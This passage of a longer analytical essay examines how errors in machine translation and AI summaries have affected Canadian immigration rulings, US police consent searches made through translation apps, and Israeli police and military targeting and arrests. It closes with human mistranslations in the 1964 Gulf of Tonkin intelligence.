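Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's reasons instead of the software. In *Safarian* (2023 FC 775), the officer's notes on a study permit consisted mostly of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond set the refusal aside because he found the reasons illogical, not because they used stock phrases. In *Khosravi* (2023 FC 805), the same judge found that an officer had not properly considered a woman's detailed explanation of her study plan. He reasoned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool like Chinook gives the officer a truncated view of the application, though he did not find that Chinook had necessarily caused the officer's failure in this case.

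A court can therefore correct the result of a bad summary without knowing whether the summary was to blame. That helps applicants because, according to Karas (2026) in *AI and accountability*, they must show how the technology affected the decision, but the information they need is often unavailable. In *Mehrara* (2024 FC 1554), Battista set aside a refusal because the officer had not answered the applicant's detailed evidence about her career plans. He did not need the material that Chinook had generated, but he warned that routinely deleting it may not be best practice, particularly when it includes risk indicators.

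Under these rulings, Adé would probably have lost if she had argued that IRCC should not have used AI. She would probably have won by arguing that her application contradicted the reasons for refusing it, since the judge could have compared the application with the letter. However, the Chinook rulings concern missing information, and an officer who relies on a language model's summary also has to look for fabrications.

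*Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes how the court dealt with an invented quotation in *Horvath* on 3 November 2026. The Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal, had taken away a man's refugee status because of a conviction in Hungary for harassing his former partner. Canada does not protect people who committed a serious non-political crime before it admitted them as refugees. To show that harassment was serious enough, the tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" this. Justice Grant found that the quotation did not appear in any of the court's rulings.

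Grant said he would have overlooked a forgotten citation or an accurate paraphrase. But the tribunal had relied on the false quotation to settle the pivotal question, so he sent the case back for reconsideration. He found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about. Nobody raised AI in the proceedings, and the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that the tribunal used it. He thinks the tribunal misunderstood the many rulings it had received and was careless. The tribunal's parent body says it directs members not to use AI in their decisions. If Ivanyi is right, carelessness alone might also explain the robot panels in Adé's letter.

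## Police searches agreed to through a translation app

A judge reviewing a refusal like Adé's can compare the letter with the application, but there may be no documents to compare when an American police officer uses a translation app to ask a driver for permission to search a car. The driver sees or hears the translated question for a few seconds and answers, and the officer, who doesn't know the language, takes the answer as a yes. If the officer finds drugs, a judge may have to decide months later what the question meant in Spanish. In some of these cases, judges have examined a single machine-translated sentence more closely than asylum tribunals usually do, and interpreters have testified about one verb.

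### What counts as consent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. A search without a warrant is unreasonable unless it fits one of a few exceptions, such as consent. The government must prove that the consent was voluntary. In the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Kansas, consent must be "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the officer must not have used pressure to get it. Giving way to an officer's authority isn't consent, although the officer doesn't have to tell the person that they may refuse.

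A driver who misunderstands a police request to search has not knowingly agreed to it, so a translation error can make the search unlawful. The judge will then usually suppress what the police found, meaning the prosecution cannot use it. In a drug case, this often leaves the prosecution with no evidence.

### The Kansas case

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on Interstate 70 for driving with a suspended registration. Murguia (2018), the federal judge in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, describes what followed. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered in Spanish or simple English. Wolting gave him a warning, then asked more questions, learned that he had $7,700 in cash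 and asked to search the car. By Wolting's account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate translated the first version as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car". The English verb "search" can mean to look through something or to look for it, but *buscar* normally means to look for. Johana Garcia, the interpreter who had transcribed the recording of the stop, testified that a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in quite those words. Sara Gardner, a second interpreter, reviewed the video and counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand a question.

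Cruz-Zamora may not have been answering the sentence Wolting remembered. The patrol car's camera recorded their voices and the sound of typing, but not the text on the laptop. On the recording, Cruz-Zamora says in Spanish that something is in front of the car and that he is "going to look for it", then asks "¿Cómo?", which can mean "How?" or "What?" Wolting asks in English whether he understands, and he says no. Wolting types again, and this time Cruz-Zamora says, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody kept the text he was agreeing to, which may have been a clearer question or something closer to an order.

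The government had some good evidence of consent. Wolting had pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car, and Cruz-Zamora stood by the road without protest during the search. His remark about the money also suggests that he knew what Wolting wanted, because a man who thinks an officer is looking for his car has no reason to worry about theft. Murguia did not discuss that remark in his analysis. But the government had to prove consent, and a yes to an unknown question from a man who had just said he was confused did not prove it. Cruz-Zamora testified that he had not understood the question or known that he had a choice, and Murguia suppressed the drugs.

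### When an imperfect translation was good enough

A year earlier, a federal judge in Texas had upheld a search requested in nearly the same Spanish words. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) summarizes the case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*. A state trooper asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. Salas Antuna opened the trunk, and the trooper found nothing and closed it. The trooper then used Google Translate and twice asked "¿Puedo buscar?", again pointing to his eyes. Salas Antuna said *sí* both times, and the second search turned up methamphetamine. The judge accepted that the Spanish was not a precise translation. But Salas Antuna had shown that he understood by opening the trunk himself, while Cruz-Zamora had done nothing comparable.

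In *Leiva*, the Seventh Circuit had also upheld a search after an officer asked "¿Puedo buscar su coche?" The driver was standing near his car, and the judges reasoned that nobody could think the officer needed help finding it. The same reasoning could apply to Cruz-Zamora's car. But it depends on the listener expecting the sentence to make sense and working out what the speaker must have meant. A driver who has just read several nonsensical sentences on the same screen may instead give up and agree.

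In April 2020, the Eighth Circuit used *Leiva* to uphold consent given through a phone app in *United States of America v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (Gruender, 2020, majority opinion). Kevin Finn, an investigator at the Omaha bus station, suspected that a checked suitcase contained drugs and used the app to ask its owner, Adan Garcia-Garcia, for permission to search his *bolsa*. A Spanish-language expert testified that the word usually means a small, soft bag such as a handbag or grocery bag, but can mean a suitcase if the speaker points at one. Garcia-Garcia, who had a small cloth bag on the bus, said yes, went outside and motioned toward the bus. Finn stopped him, pointed to the suitcase and asked "¿Permite?" ("May I?"). Garcia-Garcia raised his hands and, according to the trial court, nodded, and the suitcase turned out to contain heroin.

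Two of the three judges held that the search was lawful. Under Eighth Circuit law, the government had to show only that a reasonable officer would have believed that Garcia-Garcia understood and agreed, not that he actually understood. Finn had asked simple questions, received sensible answers and earlier pointed to the ticket for the suitcase while saying *bolsa*. Judge Kelly dissented. She thought the confusion had become obvious once Garcia-Garcia headed for the bus. She also pointed out that when Finn used the same app after the arrest to explain the right to silence, Garcia-Garcia said he could not understand it. Finn then decided that he needed an interpreter.

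The majority's test suits cases in which the officer has seen signs that the translation is working. It gives much less protection when a mistranslated word leads someone to agree confidently, because neither that person nor the officer then has any reason to look confused.

### A question that became a statement

In February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad of the Pennsylvania State Police stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza for speeding. He spoke into Google Translate on his phone, which displayed the Spanish and read it aloud, and she replied in the same way. The app mistranslated some of her replies. It translated her description of her boyfriend, a truck driver, as "a trailer", and her plan to call him as a plan to "mark" him. The Spanish verb was probably *marcar*, which means both to mark and to dial. Conrad then said he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?"

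An FBI linguist translated the app's Spanish as "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." Only the "okay?" made Conrad's sentence a question, and the app seems to have joined it to the words before it. Ramirez-Mendoza nodded and said "uh-huh", and Conrad found a large package of fentanyl.

In *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), Chief Judge Matthew Brann of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania held that Ramirez-Mendoza had not consented to the search. He reasoned that a police officer's statement that he likes to search is more coercive than a request. He also refused to infer from the app's general reliability that it had translated the officer's sentence correctly, since it "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent".

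The app had used the verb *registrar*, which Spanish speakers do use for searching a car or a suitcase, so it was a better choice than *buscar*. But the prosecutors had prepared badly and did not call the linguist to testify, and the judge ruled that he had no evidence that the word meant "to search". Ramirez-Mendoza's testimony may also have been translated poorly. She testified that she thought Conrad meant "I like check the cars, revise the cars". "Revise" is probably a literal rendering of *revisar*, which means to check or inspect and is used by many Latin Americans for a police search. If so, she understood more than the English suggests, though perhaps not that she could refuse.

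The translation error did not change the result. Police may search a car without consent or a warrant if they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability that it contains evidence of a crime. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown Conrad someone else's license, and she was driving from California to New York in a car registered to another person. Conrad had also noticed a strong smell of air freshener, a single key and two phones. These facts gave him probable cause, so the fentanyl stayed in evidence.

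Ten weeks later, Pennsylvania's Superior Court ruled on a similar stop, in which a state trooper, Jeremy Hoy, and the driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, had passed Hoy's phone back and forth. Google Translate turned some of the driver's long answers into short nonsense, including a phrase about "the suitcase with the coat over coat", and left others untranslated. Hoy asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said *sí* and took out a suitcase, but Hoy pointed to a duffel bag, which contained marijuana. Three judges upheld the search in 2020, but the court withdrew that decision and reheard the case with nine judges. Dubow (2021), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, explains why they ruled for the driver. Even if the app translated "see" perfectly, the word was vague in English, and Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy only wanted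 to see the bags.

Hoy also had a Spanish consent form in his car but did not use it. Brann described such forms, which the suspect reads and signs, as the apparent gold standard when no interpreter is available. Forms can also contain errors, and in 2002 a federal judge in Tennessee rejected one because its mistakes made it nonsensical. But once a bilingual lawyer has checked a form, every officer can use it safely, while an app produces a new, unchecked translation at every stop.

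### Consent upheld in 2023 and 2025

Courts have upheld consent when they had better evidence about what the driver understood. In *State v. Hernandez Cisneros* (Nebraska Court of Appeals, 2023), the driver testified that he thought the officer was asking where his car was, which is a plausible reading of a sentence with *buscar*. The officer could not remember exactly what he had typed. But an interpreter translated what the driver said on the body-camera recording. After reading the question, the driver asked in Spanish, "Do you want to search it? I have my clothes," and later said, "Yes, you can search it." The police found clothes and more than a pound of methamphetamine in the car.

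The court rejected the driver's argument that consent given through an app can never be valid. It did not decide whether Google Translate was accurate enough, because the driver's lawyer had not objected on that ground when the officer testified at trial.

The most recent federal appeals ruling on a search agreed to through a translation app is Griffin's opinion for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (July 2025). A Kentucky state trooper, Ethan Whitlock, typed questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to the driver, Ceja-Torres, who answered aloud in English. Ceja-Torres shook his head when Whitlock asked whether there was anything illegal in the car, and nodded when Whitlock asked to search it. The trial judge believed Whitlock's testimony that Ceja-Torres had answered appropriately and shown no confusion throughout a long conversation. Whitlock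 had also used direct wording to make mistranslation less likely. The Sixth Circuit upheld the search, and Ceja-Torres's nine-year sentence stood.

His lawyers had submitted screenshots of Google Translate turning "search" into the Spanish for "register". Griffin replied that there was no evidence that this happened at the stop, and that a driver who was asked for permission to "register" his car would have looked puzzled. The Spanish word was probably *registrar*, which means both "to register" and "to search", so the translation may have been correct. And even if this driver took it to mean "register", he might not have looked puzzled, because Whitlock had stopped him partly for a frame that covered his registration sticker.

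Whitlock also testified that in his experience, Spanish speakers either understood the translations or were obviously confused. But an officer who knows no Spanish would miss any misunderstanding that didn't cause visible confusion. The opinion relies on the trooper's account and mentions neither a recording of the conversation nor an interpreter's review of it. The ruling is good evidence that courts will accept consent given through an app, but weaker evidence that the translation was accurate. It is also unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.

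Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's factual findings. Ceja-Torres's trial judge believed the trooper, while Carmenates's trial judge found that a language barrier had kept the driver from understanding. Appeals courts upheld both findings. Two drivers with similar evidence could therefore get different results.

Asking for consent in English can be worse than using a translation app. In *State v. Arce* (Osowik, 2025), an Ohio detective sergeant named Moore refused three times to speak to someone on the driver's phone who could have interpreted. She asked the driver in English, "You're good if we look?", then told him, "I said you're okay with us looking in the vehicle." He shrugged and said, "No problem." After finding cocaine, she began to read him his rights in English, saw that he did not understand and called an interpreter. The Ohio appeals court thought it made no sense to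 treat his English as good enough to consent to the search but not to understand his rights. It upheld the suppression of the evidence, although one judge called the case close.

### Reliance on the app in good faith

Courts suppress evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, so they make an exception for officers who reasonably rely on someone else's mistake. In *Herring v. United States*, the Supreme Court applied this good-faith exception to an officer who relied on a police database that wrongly listed a warrant for Herring's arrest. The Texas judge applied it to the officer's reliance on Google Translate in Salas Antuna's case. In Kansas, the government argued that Wolting, too, had relied on Google's mistake, and that an officer who knows no Spanish could not check a live interpreter's work either.

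Murguia rejected the argument. He thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask a driver's name or destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when better options existed. Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, although he had not known that one was available. The Tenth Circuit had also never extended the exception to an officer's own factual mistake, and Cruz-Zamora's lawyers argued that the mistake in this case was Wolting's.

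The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, also opposes the exception. Police build warrant databases so that officers know whom to arrest, and the databases are usually accurate. But according to the post, it was common knowledge that Google Translate gave only a rough idea of what someone was saying, so an officer who used it for a precise legal request should have expected it to fail.

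That argument has weakened as the software has improved. A current language model that knows a police officer is speaking to a driver would probably translate "Can I search your car?" correctly, so an officer would have more reason to trust it. The point about better options still holds, because an officer with a checked Spanish form in the car has little reason to rely on an unchecked sentence, even one that is probably right. The government's comparison with interpreters is also incomplete, because an interpreter can see that a driver is puzzled and tell the officer, while a basic app only translates the next sentence it receives.

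The exception matters less in courts that apply the Eighth Circuit's test. If consent depends on what a reasonable officer would have believed, the test already accounts for reasonable mistakes about the translation. Conrad would probably have failed even this test, because Brann thought that after the app produced such strange sentences, a reasonable officer would have checked whether he was being understood.

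### Why courts can find these errors

The evidence in the six app cases since 2018 shows how much depends on what survives from the roadside.

| Driver or passenger | Surviving evidence of the question | Expert help with the Spanish | Consent | Drugs allowed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz-Zamora | Trooper's memory of what he typed | Two interpreters testified | Not proved | No |
| Garcia-Garcia | Both sides agreed on *bolsa* | Language expert testified | Valid | Yes |
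| Ramirez-Mendoza | Recording of the app's speech | FBI transcript, but no linguist testified | Not proved | Yes, on other grounds |
| Carmenates | Recording of the stop | None | Not valid | No |
| Hernandez Cisneros | Officer's memory of what he typed | Interpreter translated the recording | Valid | Yes |
| Ceja-Torres | Trooper's testimony | None mentioned | Valid | Yes |

Courts can catch a mistranslated request partly because police cars and uniforms now carry cameras. An interpreter can replay the recording to check a single word, which is impossible with an unrecorded asylum interview. The defense lawyer has a strong reason to look for the error, because a successful challenge may end the case. Gaps in the evidence usually count against the government, which has to prove consent and could have kept better records.

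The recording can also show that the translation worked, as it did in Nebraska. An officer's memory is a poor substitute for a recording. In the Ohio case, Moore had left her body camera charging at the office. She first testified that she had asked whether the driver minded a search, then admitted under cross-examination that she had used the blunter words. The court noted that her testimony also differed from her written report.

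Typing the request removes much of this protection, because the camera may record only the driver's reply. Neither Wolting nor the Nebraska officer could say exactly what he had typed, and Finn could not recall all the questions he had put through the app. A saved copy of the request and its translation would let any bilingual reader check the translation quickly. It would have settled the question that decided the Kansas case, though it would not prove that the driver had understood the translation.

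### Searches that no court reviews

Every defendant in the table was carrying drugs, or was in charge of a bag or car that contained them. The table can't be used to estimate how often searches of this kind find anything, because it includes only searches that led to court cases. If the police search a car and find nothing, prosecutors file no charge, no lawyer asks for the recording and nobody translates it.

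A handful of suppression rulings can't establish how often apps mistranslate requests to search, because many of the errors may never reach a court. Suppose officers search 1,000 cars after drivers say yes through an app, and 100 of those drivers misunderstood the question. If 20 of the 100 have something illegal in the car, the other 80 drive away and no court hears about their searches. If half of the 20 challenge the search and half of those challenges succeed, the courts correct five of the 100 errors. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

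The cases show how such searches can go unreviewed. The Texas trooper found nothing when he first searched Salas Antuna's trunk. If he had stopped there, no judge would have considered whether the driver understood the question. Ramirez-Mendoza said that officers in Arizona had searched her car with a drug dog during the same trip, and she later testified that she had consented. Neither side offered evidence of what those officers had said to her, or in which language. The Arizona search became known only because another officer found fentanyl in Pennsylvania.

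People whom the police never charge can complain or sue, but only if they know that something went wrong. Carmenates testified that he "didn't think that [he] had the option to say no". A driver who mistakes a translated request for an order may never learn that it was a request or have reason to suspect the translation.

Suppression can help these drivers indirectly if officers respond to the rulings by using checked forms or calling interpreters. Police departments could find the errors directly by having a bilingual reviewer watch recordings of a sample of all searches made with an app, including those that found nothing. Officers would also have to save the text, because the recordings might capture only the sound of typing.

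## Arabic messages translated for the Israeli police and military

Unlike a driver who answers a question on a trooper's phone, people whose posts and calls the authorities translate for their own use usually don't know that software is translating their words, so they can't correct the result. Israeli police and soldiers monitor Palestinians' Arabic messages, though many of them can't read Arabic. In 2017, this led to an arrest that the police admitted was a mistake. Intelligence officers have since described translation errors in the selection of targets during the war in Gaza.

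### The arrest over a morning greeting

On 15 October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a photograph on his Facebook page. It showed him leaning against a bulldozer at his workplace in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with a one-word Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (Haaretz, 2017). Someone notified the police of the post. Attackers had previously run people over with bulldozers, and the officers suspected that he was threatening to do the same.

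No Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the police arrested the man. They realized their mistake only while questioning him and released him after a few hours. It is unclear from the reports whether an Arabic speaker eventually read the caption or the man explained it himself.

The West Bank district police told Haaretz that a mistranslation had led to the Palestinian man's arrest and agreed that his Facebook caption meant "good morning". Luba Samri, a police spokeswoman, told the news agency AFP only that officers had detained a man on suspicion of incitement and "immediately released" him once the suspicion proved false. Police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's details, according to AFP's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Facebook admitted the error. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in its language technologies group,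 apologized to the man and his family but added that such mistakes "might happen from time to time", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*.

The photograph seems to have made the false translation more convincing. Officers who had already read "attack them" took the bulldozer in it as evidence of a plan, although bulldozers are ordinary on a building site. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) describes the man as smiling and holding a cup of coffee and a cigarette, and the coffee suits a morning greeting.

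### How a greeting could become a threat

Facebook never explained the error publicly. The caption was a single verb form of six Arabic letters, rather than the textbook greeting, *sabah al-kheir*. The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017) prints the word. It is short for a colloquial blessing, "may God give them a good morning", according to a reader's comment on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The comments on that post propose three explanations for the error.

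| Possible cause | What the software would have read | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped the fourth letter | "Hurts them" | None obvious |
| It replaced the second letter | "Slaughters them" | The output was the milder "hurt" |
| It chose a rare dictionary meaning of the correct word | "Attacks them in the morning" | Ordinary speakers don't use the word this way |

The first explanation fits best because it accounts directly for the English output. Software that splits words into small pieces can treat an unfamiliar dialect form as a misspelling of a word in its training data. The Hebrew translation may have added to the alarm. One commenter notes that the Hebrew verb displayed can also refer to milder harm, including insults, but that a closely related noun is the everyday word for a terrorist attack.

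The officers could have checked the translation against a second program without knowing any Arabic. Another commenter put the same word into Google Translate and got "Become them". Such a large disagreement would have been a good reason to show the caption to an Arabic speaker.

Errors like this one may be rare, but they can still make up most of what monitoring software flags. Suppose the authorities translate a million harmless messages and 20 real threats. The software recognizes all 20 threats and wrongly turns one harmless message in 10,000 into a threat, so it flags 120 messages, 100 of them harmless. An officer who has found the software reliable for years would be wrong to trust its flags, because five out of six are false. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen when real threats are much rarer than harmless messages. Checking the flags before making arrests would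 take little work, since an Arabic speaker would have to read only 120 messages.

That check would not find threats that the software had translated as harmless. A person familiar with the army's systems told The Washington Post, for an investigation in December 2024, that Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb. The software couldn't distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit, so a correct translation could still mislead the reader. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had also found that some of the army's Arabic-language systems failed to interpret important slang.

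### The word for "payment"

In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli army uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls, texts and audio messages. The army can then compare the results with the output of its own targeting systems. Microsoft data reviewed by AP showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In March 2024, the army's use of the two companies' AI was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the attack. That figure covers all kinds of AI, and the data did not identify the models. AP noted that OpenAI's speech program Whisper can invent violent language that nobody spoke, but did not establish that the army used Whisper.

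One intelligence officer told AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, he said, the software chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can refer to either a payment or the grip on a grenade launcher's tube, and the person checking its work did not notice at first. The error could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists, but the officer said he happened to be there and caught it.

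AP does not print the Arabic word. It may be *qabda*, which means a grip and comes from a root also used for receiving money. The error is hard to catch because a reviewer who looks up the word will find the weapon part listed and may conclude that the software was right. The reviewer needs the rest of the conversation to tell which meaning the speaker intended, and a mention of a sum of money or a late transfer would probably settle it. The software's error rate on ordinary sentences is a poor measure of this risk, which comes from the few words that have both a civilian and a military meaning.

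Later retellings have changed the story. In an August interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said that the software had taken "payment" to mean "payload" and "added people to a targeting list". AP did not mention a payload and reported only that the error could have added people to target lists. Khlaaf also blamed a large language model, while AP did not specify the kind of software. In both accounts, someone caught the error.

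The same officer described another mistake, which did reach people's files. The system had identified a list of high school students as potential militants. The list was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, with the names of at least 1,000 pupils taking exams in one part of Gaza. It was attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence against them. AP does not say whether a translation error was involved. An Arabic reader who opened the file would have had good reason to doubt that it was a list of fighters.

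### The extra step between the profile and the recording

The army told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter version of the investigation, says only that a person who knows Arabic "is supposed to check". In the "payment" case, someone checked the translation but missed the error, at least at first. AP does not say whether that person knew Arabic or had listened to the call.

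The design of the files makes it easy to skip the translation and the original audio. When the system links an intercepted call to a person's profile, the profile shows the time of the call and the names and numbers of the people on it. An analyst has to take an extra step to read the translated transcript or hear the recording. Without that step, the analyst knows who spoke and when, but not what they said. The transcript is in fluent Hebrew, with no sign of where the software had to choose between two meanings. Only the recording contains the Arabic words, the tone of voice and anything the transcription program misheard, and it is useful only to someone who understands the dialect.

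Listening to a recorded call also takes as long as the call itself. The Washington Post reported that analysts spent between three minutes and five hours vetting a recommended target early in the war, and the shortest of those reviews would not leave time to hear a ten-minute call. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli army, told AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that the army was now approving hundreds a week. The intelligence officer who caught the "payment" error worried that young officers, some under 20, would jump to conclusions when they had to find targets quickly. AP's sources describe the extra step of listening and the pressure to work quickly, but none says how often analysts skip the recording.

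Lavender, a program that scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, draws partly on intercepted calls, according to AP. Two people told The Washington Post that the army at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, then cut this to one at the start of the war. Neither report says whether a machine-translated call could serve as that piece. If it could, the same mistranslation might raise a person's score and then seem to confirm it.

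Senior commanders were poorly placed to notice such errors because the daily reports they used to review potential targets did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. They therefore could not tell when to ask who had checked the Arabic. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew which recommendations came from an algorithm.

### Deaths and the limits of the evidence

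Nobody has publicly traced a named person's death to a translation error, and the strike that AP describes in most detail has no known connection to one. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit Hoda Hijazi's car. She survived, but her mother and her three daughters, aged 10 to 14, died. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to AP that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a house and that the error could have come at any stage, from faulty earlier information about the house to a strike on the wrong vehicle. The army denied using AI systems during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

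The evidence for the "payment" story is also thin, because it comes from one anonymous officer, with no date, place or document. AP interviewed six current and former members of the army, most of them anonymously because they had no permission to discuss sensitive operations. The officer's account is still credible, because he described a specific, ordinary error, said that someone caught it and claimed no deaths from it. But "targeting mistakes" could mean wrong names on a list or bombs on the wrong house, and AP does not say which.

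No one has published a count of errors or of translated calls, so machine translation's error rate cannot be compared with that of human linguists, who have also made serious mistakes with intercepted messages. The army says that its AI tools make intelligence more accurate and have often helped to reduce civilian casualties, but it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this for translation.

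Officers can describe only the errors that someone noticed. The police discovered the mistranslation behind the construction worker's arrest because they could question him about his caption. After an airstrike, the person who could have explained the mistranslated word may be dead, and the army may still believe the translation was correct.

### Arrests in the West Bank since 2023

A March 2025 investigation suggests that soldiers may still choose people to arrest without an Arabic speaker reading the evidence. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the intelligence corps' Unit 8200 uses small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. Commanders in the West Bank can read the translations and pick suspects from them without knowing Arabic or going through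 the unit's language centers. The army's statement to AP was about identifying targets, and it isn't clear whether the same rule applies to arrests.

A wrong translation could do more lasting harm in these cases than it did in 2017. Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough to put a Palestinian in administrative detention, which means six months in prison without charge, on undisclosed evidence, and can be extended. The construction worker could explain his public post to the police, but a detainee who never learns which phone call the army relied on can't point out that it was about a payment. The sources thought accuracy was a less pressing problem in the West Bank than the number of arrests the tools made possible. One said that sometimes "it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

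The army was also training a much larger language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, which it obtained partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic. A model trained on everyday speech should be less likely to misread a word like the one in the Facebook caption. But critics object to training it on the private conversations of people not suspected of a crime. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the army had started using the model.

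The army has meanwhile lost some of its earlier confidence in software. Before the war, Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists, three people told The Washington Post, and Yossi Sariel, who became its commander in 2021, had predicted in a book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years. In July 2025, the head of military intelligence ordered Arabic training for staff in technical jobs too, aiming to reach half of the directorate by 2026, according to JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic, Islamic training after Oct. 7 failures*. A senior officer said the lessons could not make soldiers as fluent as villagers but could "instill in them doubt". In 2017, an officer with a few months of Arabic would probably have seen that the caption shared three letters with the word for "morning" and asked someone who knew the dialect.

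In September 2026, the army repeated that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, The Jerusalem Post). Human officers also decided to arrest the construction worker, and they based that decision on a two-word Hebrew translation.

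## Human translation and summary errors in two intelligence failures

Intelligence agencies made errors like the Israeli ones long before they used software to translate and summarize. Two of the best-documented cases came before American wars. In August 1964 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, mistranslated a North Vietnamese message. In 2002 and 2003 American agencies passed on false reports about Iraq's weapons and wrote summaries that hid their own doubts. People wrote all of these texts, and other people were supposed to check them. Both cases are famous because they ended badly, so they show how human review fails but not how often linguists and analysts make mistakes. Machine errors should be compared with these human failures, not with perfect review.

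### The battle in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack, which never happened. The fullest account of the intelligence errors is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the NSA historian Robert Hanyok published in the agency's classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, senior NSA officials tried to block its release. The New York Times reported that the officials feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq. The NSA released it in 2005.

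The first error came before the destroyers opened fire. Marines at a listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted the first part of a message telling three boats to prepare for what the marines translated as "military operations". The message named no target, but the marines sent an urgent alert that the North Vietnamese might be planning to attack the destroyers. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or a movement, and the boats were salvaging two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August.

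Navy linguists at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same message as an instruction about refueling. Because it looked routine, they sent their version at a lower priority, and it went out about two hours after the shooting had stopped. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, did not know that the message itself did not mention an attack, which was the marines' interpretation. He was already expecting torpedo boats when contacts began appearing and vanishing on his radar. The *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds. At almost the moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the damaged boats were about to be towed to port.

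Herrick soon told his superiors that he doubted much of what his crews had reported, and officials in Washington wanted proof. They thought a translation that NSA issued at 2:33 that afternoon, Washington time, provided it. The linguists at San Miguel had reported the same intercepts almost three hours earlier, with a different meaning.

| San Miguel's reports | NSA's translation |
|---|---|
| "We shot at two enemy airplanes and at least one was damaged" | Two enemy planes shot down "in the battle area" and another damaged |
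| "We sacrificed two comrades but all are brave" | "We sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay" |
| A separate message, four minutes later, about aircraft falling into the sea | The same words, joined to the first message |

The change from "comrades" to "ships" is hard to explain as a slip, because the usual Vietnamese for "comrade" is *dong chi*, while the North Vietnamese navy's word for a boat was *tau*, often shortened to "T". Hanyok could not find out who made the change or why. But it made the message fit Herrick's report of sinking two boats that night. Two dead comrades fitted the earlier battle, in which one of the torpedo boats had probably lost two men.

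Joining the two messages did as much damage. The first, about shooting at planes and losing two men, matched North Vietnamese claims about 2 August. The second had its own North Vietnamese file number, so it was not a continuation of the first. It probably came from lookouts who had watched American flares and star shells drop into the sea on 4 August. Together, the messages read like one unit's account of a battle on the night of 4 August.

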